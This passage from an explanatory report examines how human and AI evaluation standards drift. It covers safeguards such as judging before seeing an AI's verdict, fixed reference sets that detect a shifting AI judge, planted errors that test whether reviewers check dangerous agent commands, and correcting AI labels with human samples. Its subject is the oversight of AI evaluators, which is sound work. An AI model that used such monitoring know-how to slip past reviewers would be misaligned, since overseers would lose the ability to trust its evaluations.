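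They also require someone to know which items are bad. Chen and colleagues didn't know which answers on Chatbot Arena were bad, so they couldn't tell whether visitors had become more demanding or better at noticing flaws. For a norm such as how much AI editing is acceptable, "bad" can only mean bad by an earlier standard, and sensitivity then measures how well a reviewer can still tell which items fail that standard.

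### Telling revision from drift

Once a standard has clearly moved, three checks help determine whether people moved it for good reasons: whether anyone gave reasons, whether the facts behind the old rule changed, and whether the people affected would have agreed to the change in advance. The table applies these checks to QEMU's proposal to permit some AI-assisted patches and to Steam's narrower disclosure form.

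| | QEMU | Steam |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons given? | Yes, in detail and open to reply | Yes, briefly, in the form |
| Facts changed? | The tools had improved, but the copyright question was still open | AI had spread to ordinary tools, but artists' concerns remained |
| Agreed in advance? | To relaxing the ban, under conditions that had only partly come about | Probably by many developers, but not by many games workers |

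QEMU does well because Berrangé said when the ban began that he expected it to relax as the law became clearer and the tools matured, so contributors who accepted the ban knew roughly what would end it. By May 2026, only the tools had clearly changed. A contributor who supported the ban for copyright reasons could fairly object that QEMU was relaxing it too early, and Bonzini's reply that other projects had avoided serious trouble is weaker evidence than a court ruling would be. His limit of 20 lines for bug fixes partly meets the objection, since QEMU could easily remove such small changes.

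Steam's reason fits the part of the old rule meant to inform shoppers. But Valve had also acknowledged artists' worries about exploitation, and the spread of AI didn't remove those. It's also harder to say whose agreement counts. Developers fill in the form, and many would welcome less work, but shoppers rely on it and artists may lose jobs over what it leaves out. Valve's change was a revision, but the case for it was weaker than the case for QEMU's.

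The word "advance" matters because people whose standard has already moved will probably approve of a rule that matches it, so a vote held afterwards may only confirm the drift. By then it is too late to find out what they would have said two years earlier. But when an institution adopts a rule, it can write down what evidence would make it change the rule, roughly as Berrangé did.

### Safeguards and what they cost

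#### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

The simplest protection against anchoring is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) used this method to build reference labels for 120 recorded AI-agent tasks. Two people labelled every task separately, without seeing any automated evaluator's output. Schroeder's crowdworkers accepted most of GPT-4's suggestions, which shows how much this precaution can matter.

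The drawback is that people lose the AI's help. Choi's experts worked about half as fast without it. Dietz points out that giving one score to a long, complex answer is hard work, that experts become inconsistent and miss details when tired, and that they tend to refine their standards as they go. The two people in the agent study also found it comparatively hard to agree on whether an agent had complied with its policy.

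Having reviewers judge before they see the AI's verdict doesn't stop slow drift either. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, people always answered before they saw the classifier's answer, yet over many rounds they still moved towards it, because each answer could be influenced by what they had seen in earlier rounds. A company that wants an independent standard therefore needs some reviewers who go at least several months at a time without seeing the AI's verdicts. This keeps them from learning the AI's habits on the job, though they may still use chatbots at home.

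#### A fixed reference set

A fixed reference set is a collection of items that people judged without AI and that nobody changes afterwards. Li used one to tell whether a falling score meant a worse product or a stricter AI judge. The judge kept re-scoring old items with known human labels, mixed among the new ones. If its scores on the old items changed, the judge itself must have changed, because the product couldn't affect those scores.

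The method worked much better with a larger reference set and more frequent re-scoring. With 200 reference items and one re-scored at every fifth position, it detected a real change of judge in all 60 test runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 items and one re-scored at every twentieth position, it detected the same change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. In a test of the smaller set with a larger artificial shift, the monitor wrongly attributed the judge's shift to the product in 48 of 60 runs, which is worse than missing it.

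The larger set wasn't very expensive because a cheap judge did most of the judging. The whole system cost about 64% as much as running the expensive judge on every item. But it was slow, typically needing about 500 items to detect the subtle change. Checking people would cost much more, since every re-judged item takes a reviewer's time.

Evaluators can also use a reference to correct a measurement afterwards. Seventeen of the 18 models that Chen and colleagues examined closely on Chatbot Arena seemed to be getting worse. The researchers estimated the general change in standards from other pairs of models and subtracted it, which cut the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

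Zhang and colleagues made a similar correction. After their first round, they tuned an AI evaluator to the participants' ratings and used it to pick new ideas for the second. The new ideas seemed better, but the improvement disappeared once the researchers allowed for the change in ratings of the repeated human idea. Each person rated only one repeated idea, so the correction was noisy and could have hidden a modest real improvement. Repeating more ideas would have made the correction more reliable.

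Reference sets also become less useful over time. Reviewers may remember the items, and models may train on them if they become public. Ofqual's *Opportunities for improving quality of marking* mentions an earlier concern that publishing its consistency figures might compromise live monitoring. Dietz and colleagues add that items from old systems may not show much about how well a judge handles new kinds of output. An organisation can keep the set secret, show each reviewer only part of it, and regularly add new items without removing the old ones.

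#### Planted errors

Planted errors show whether reviewers are checking at all. Borrowing from security work, Dietz and colleagues propose inserting wrong AI labels at random and rewarding people who find them. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands worked similarly and revealed a lack of checking that approval records alone couldn't have shown.

Planted errors measure only how often reviewers catch bad items. An organisation also needs to test reviewers with items it knows are good, or it will praise those who reject everything. If a reviewer handles 200 items a day and 5% are tests, half of them bad, she sees five planted errors a day and would need 20 working days to reach the 100 required for a reliable estimate. She would spend about a twentieth of her effort on items used only for testing.

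Realistic errors are hard to write, and obvious ones make the review look better than it is. The overseers in the restaurant study might have looked better than they were, too, if someone had measured only how many errors they caught. Planting errors can also change how well reviewers perform. People tend to miss rare targets, so if only 1% of real items are bad, planting more may keep reviewers alert. That is useful, but the measured catch rate will then be too high for teams that do the same work without planted errors. If a reviewer approves a planted error, the system has to remove it before anyone relies on it.

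#### People write the criteria and AI applies them

Dietz proposes a different split of the work, in which an expert decides what a good answer must contain and an AI looks for those points in thousands of answers. In her example about the demand for avocados, an expert reads some answers, highlights a passage on crime in Mexico, and notes that the popularity of avocados has led to more criminal activity. An AI turns the note into a question that it can check against every answer. The expert marks each point as essential, desirable or something to avoid, and can see which answers the point would match before settling on its wording.

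The expert lists the essential points first. The AI may then tidy the wording but may not add points. This guards against anchoring, because the expert sets the criterion before seeing any suggestion from the AI. The lists also serve as a written record. If a reviewer called an answer good in 2024 and bad in 2026, the reason may not be clear from the verdicts alone, but anyone comparing the lists can see that the later one has an extra essential point.

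There is less evidence for this safeguard than for the others. Dietz presents a prototype but reports no test of whether it produces better or steadier judgments. Experts have to write a list for every question, which is practical for a benchmark but perhaps not for the hundreds of commands a coding agent runs. The AI still judges whether an answer makes each point on the list well enough, so a more lenient model could raise the scores even if the list stays the same.

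Another risk comes from the last step, in which experts check whether the final ranking agrees with their own impression and may adjust the weights. This helps them find badly worded criteria, but if an expert's impression has drifted, she may adjust the weights until the list has drifted too. Keeping a dated copy of every version would at least make this visible.

#### Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

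When there are too many items for people to judge, they can judge a random sample and use it to correct the AI's figures. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

corrected rate = AI's rate on all items + (people's rate on the sample − AI's rate on the sample)

Suppose an AI judge approves 90% of 10,000 actions. People judge 400 of them at random and approve 83%, while the AI approved 93% of the same 400. The corrected rate is 90 + (83 − 93) = 80%. The human figure of 83% would have been slightly too high on its own, because the AI's higher approval rate on the sample (93%, against 90% overall) indicates that the sample happened to contain more good actions than usual.

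Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tested more elaborate versions on three collections of about 3,000 to 4,300 texts, using 300 to 500 human judgments for each. They estimated, for example, how hate speech differed between social media platforms. Their best method kept the AI's probability for each category instead of only its top choice, and learned from the human sample how to use those probabilities. It gave smaller errors than the same human judgments alone, with each of three AI models and on each collection.

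Correcting the AI's labels sometimes increased the error, as it did for all three models in the collection of reports about protests. Correction removes the AI's bias but adds noise from the small sample, and when the bias is small, the noise can add more error than the correction removes. Correction is still a sensible precaution, because nobody knows how large the bias is until people have checked some of the labels.

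The method also depends completely on the reviewers' judgments. Wang and Li warn that it "cannot correct systematic errors shared by the reference labels themselves". Suppose the reviewers in the example have become more lenient and would have approved only 73% of the sample two years ago. By the old standard, the right figure is 70%, but the calculation still gives 80%. Judging 4,000 actions instead of 400 would only make the wrong figure more precise. In the two-equation model, this correction moves the judge's standard towards the reviewers' standard but does not stop the reviewers' standard from drifting.

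The remedy is to have the same reviewers judge part of a fixed reference set without AI. If they approve ten percentage points more of it than the original reviewers did, their leniency may have inflated the corrected 80% about as much as the AI's leniency inflated its original figure.

### When the old standard was wrong

A fixed standard may preserve old mistakes. *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers* notes that seeding implicitly treats the principal examiner's marks as correct, so any difference from them counts as an error. An examiner who recognises an unusual but valid answer that the senior examiners missed will look inaccurate. Similarly, a journal's reference set from early 2023 might classify a chatbot-polished paragraph as misconduct, and an editor who now passes it would seem to have drifted even if she has good reasons.

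Li accepts that if the idea of quality behind the human labels changes, an AI judge will disagree with the labels without having become worse, and someone will have to renew them. But an organisation that replaces old labels whenever people disagree with them no longer has a fixed reference, and the new labels will reflect any drift in those people's standards.

A team that revises its standard can keep a reference point by saving both the original and the revised labels. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, the two people who labelled the agents' work found they read one criterion differently. They met once, following a procedure they had announced beforehand, and agreed that an agent complied with its policy if the final result did, even if it had made and corrected mistakes along the way. They then judged all the cases again separately. Both now called more of them compliant, so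 the standard had become looser. The researchers kept the original labels and wrote down a justification for each label they settled afterwards, so a reader who thinks corrected mistakes should count against an agent can still use the first set.

Chen and colleagues likewise recommend publishing two scores, one by a fixed standard and one by the current standard, because users' needs may really have grown. If this year's work passes 70% of the time by the fixed standard and 82% by the current one, readers can see that 12 points of any apparent improvement come from the change of standard.

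Applying two standards requires extra judging, though a sample of the work is enough. It is harder to find people who can still apply the old standard after several years. NAEP qualifies new scorers partly by having them mark answers from earlier years, and it keeps notes on how scorers handled answers that the scoring guide didn't cover. A journal or an AI company could train a few reviewers on its old reference set in the same way.

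The record should also include the reason for each change, in enough detail for someone to check it later. If a journal allowed AI editing because chatbots had stopped changing the meaning of sentences, a future editor can test whether that is still true of the tools authors use, and bring back the old rule if it isn't.
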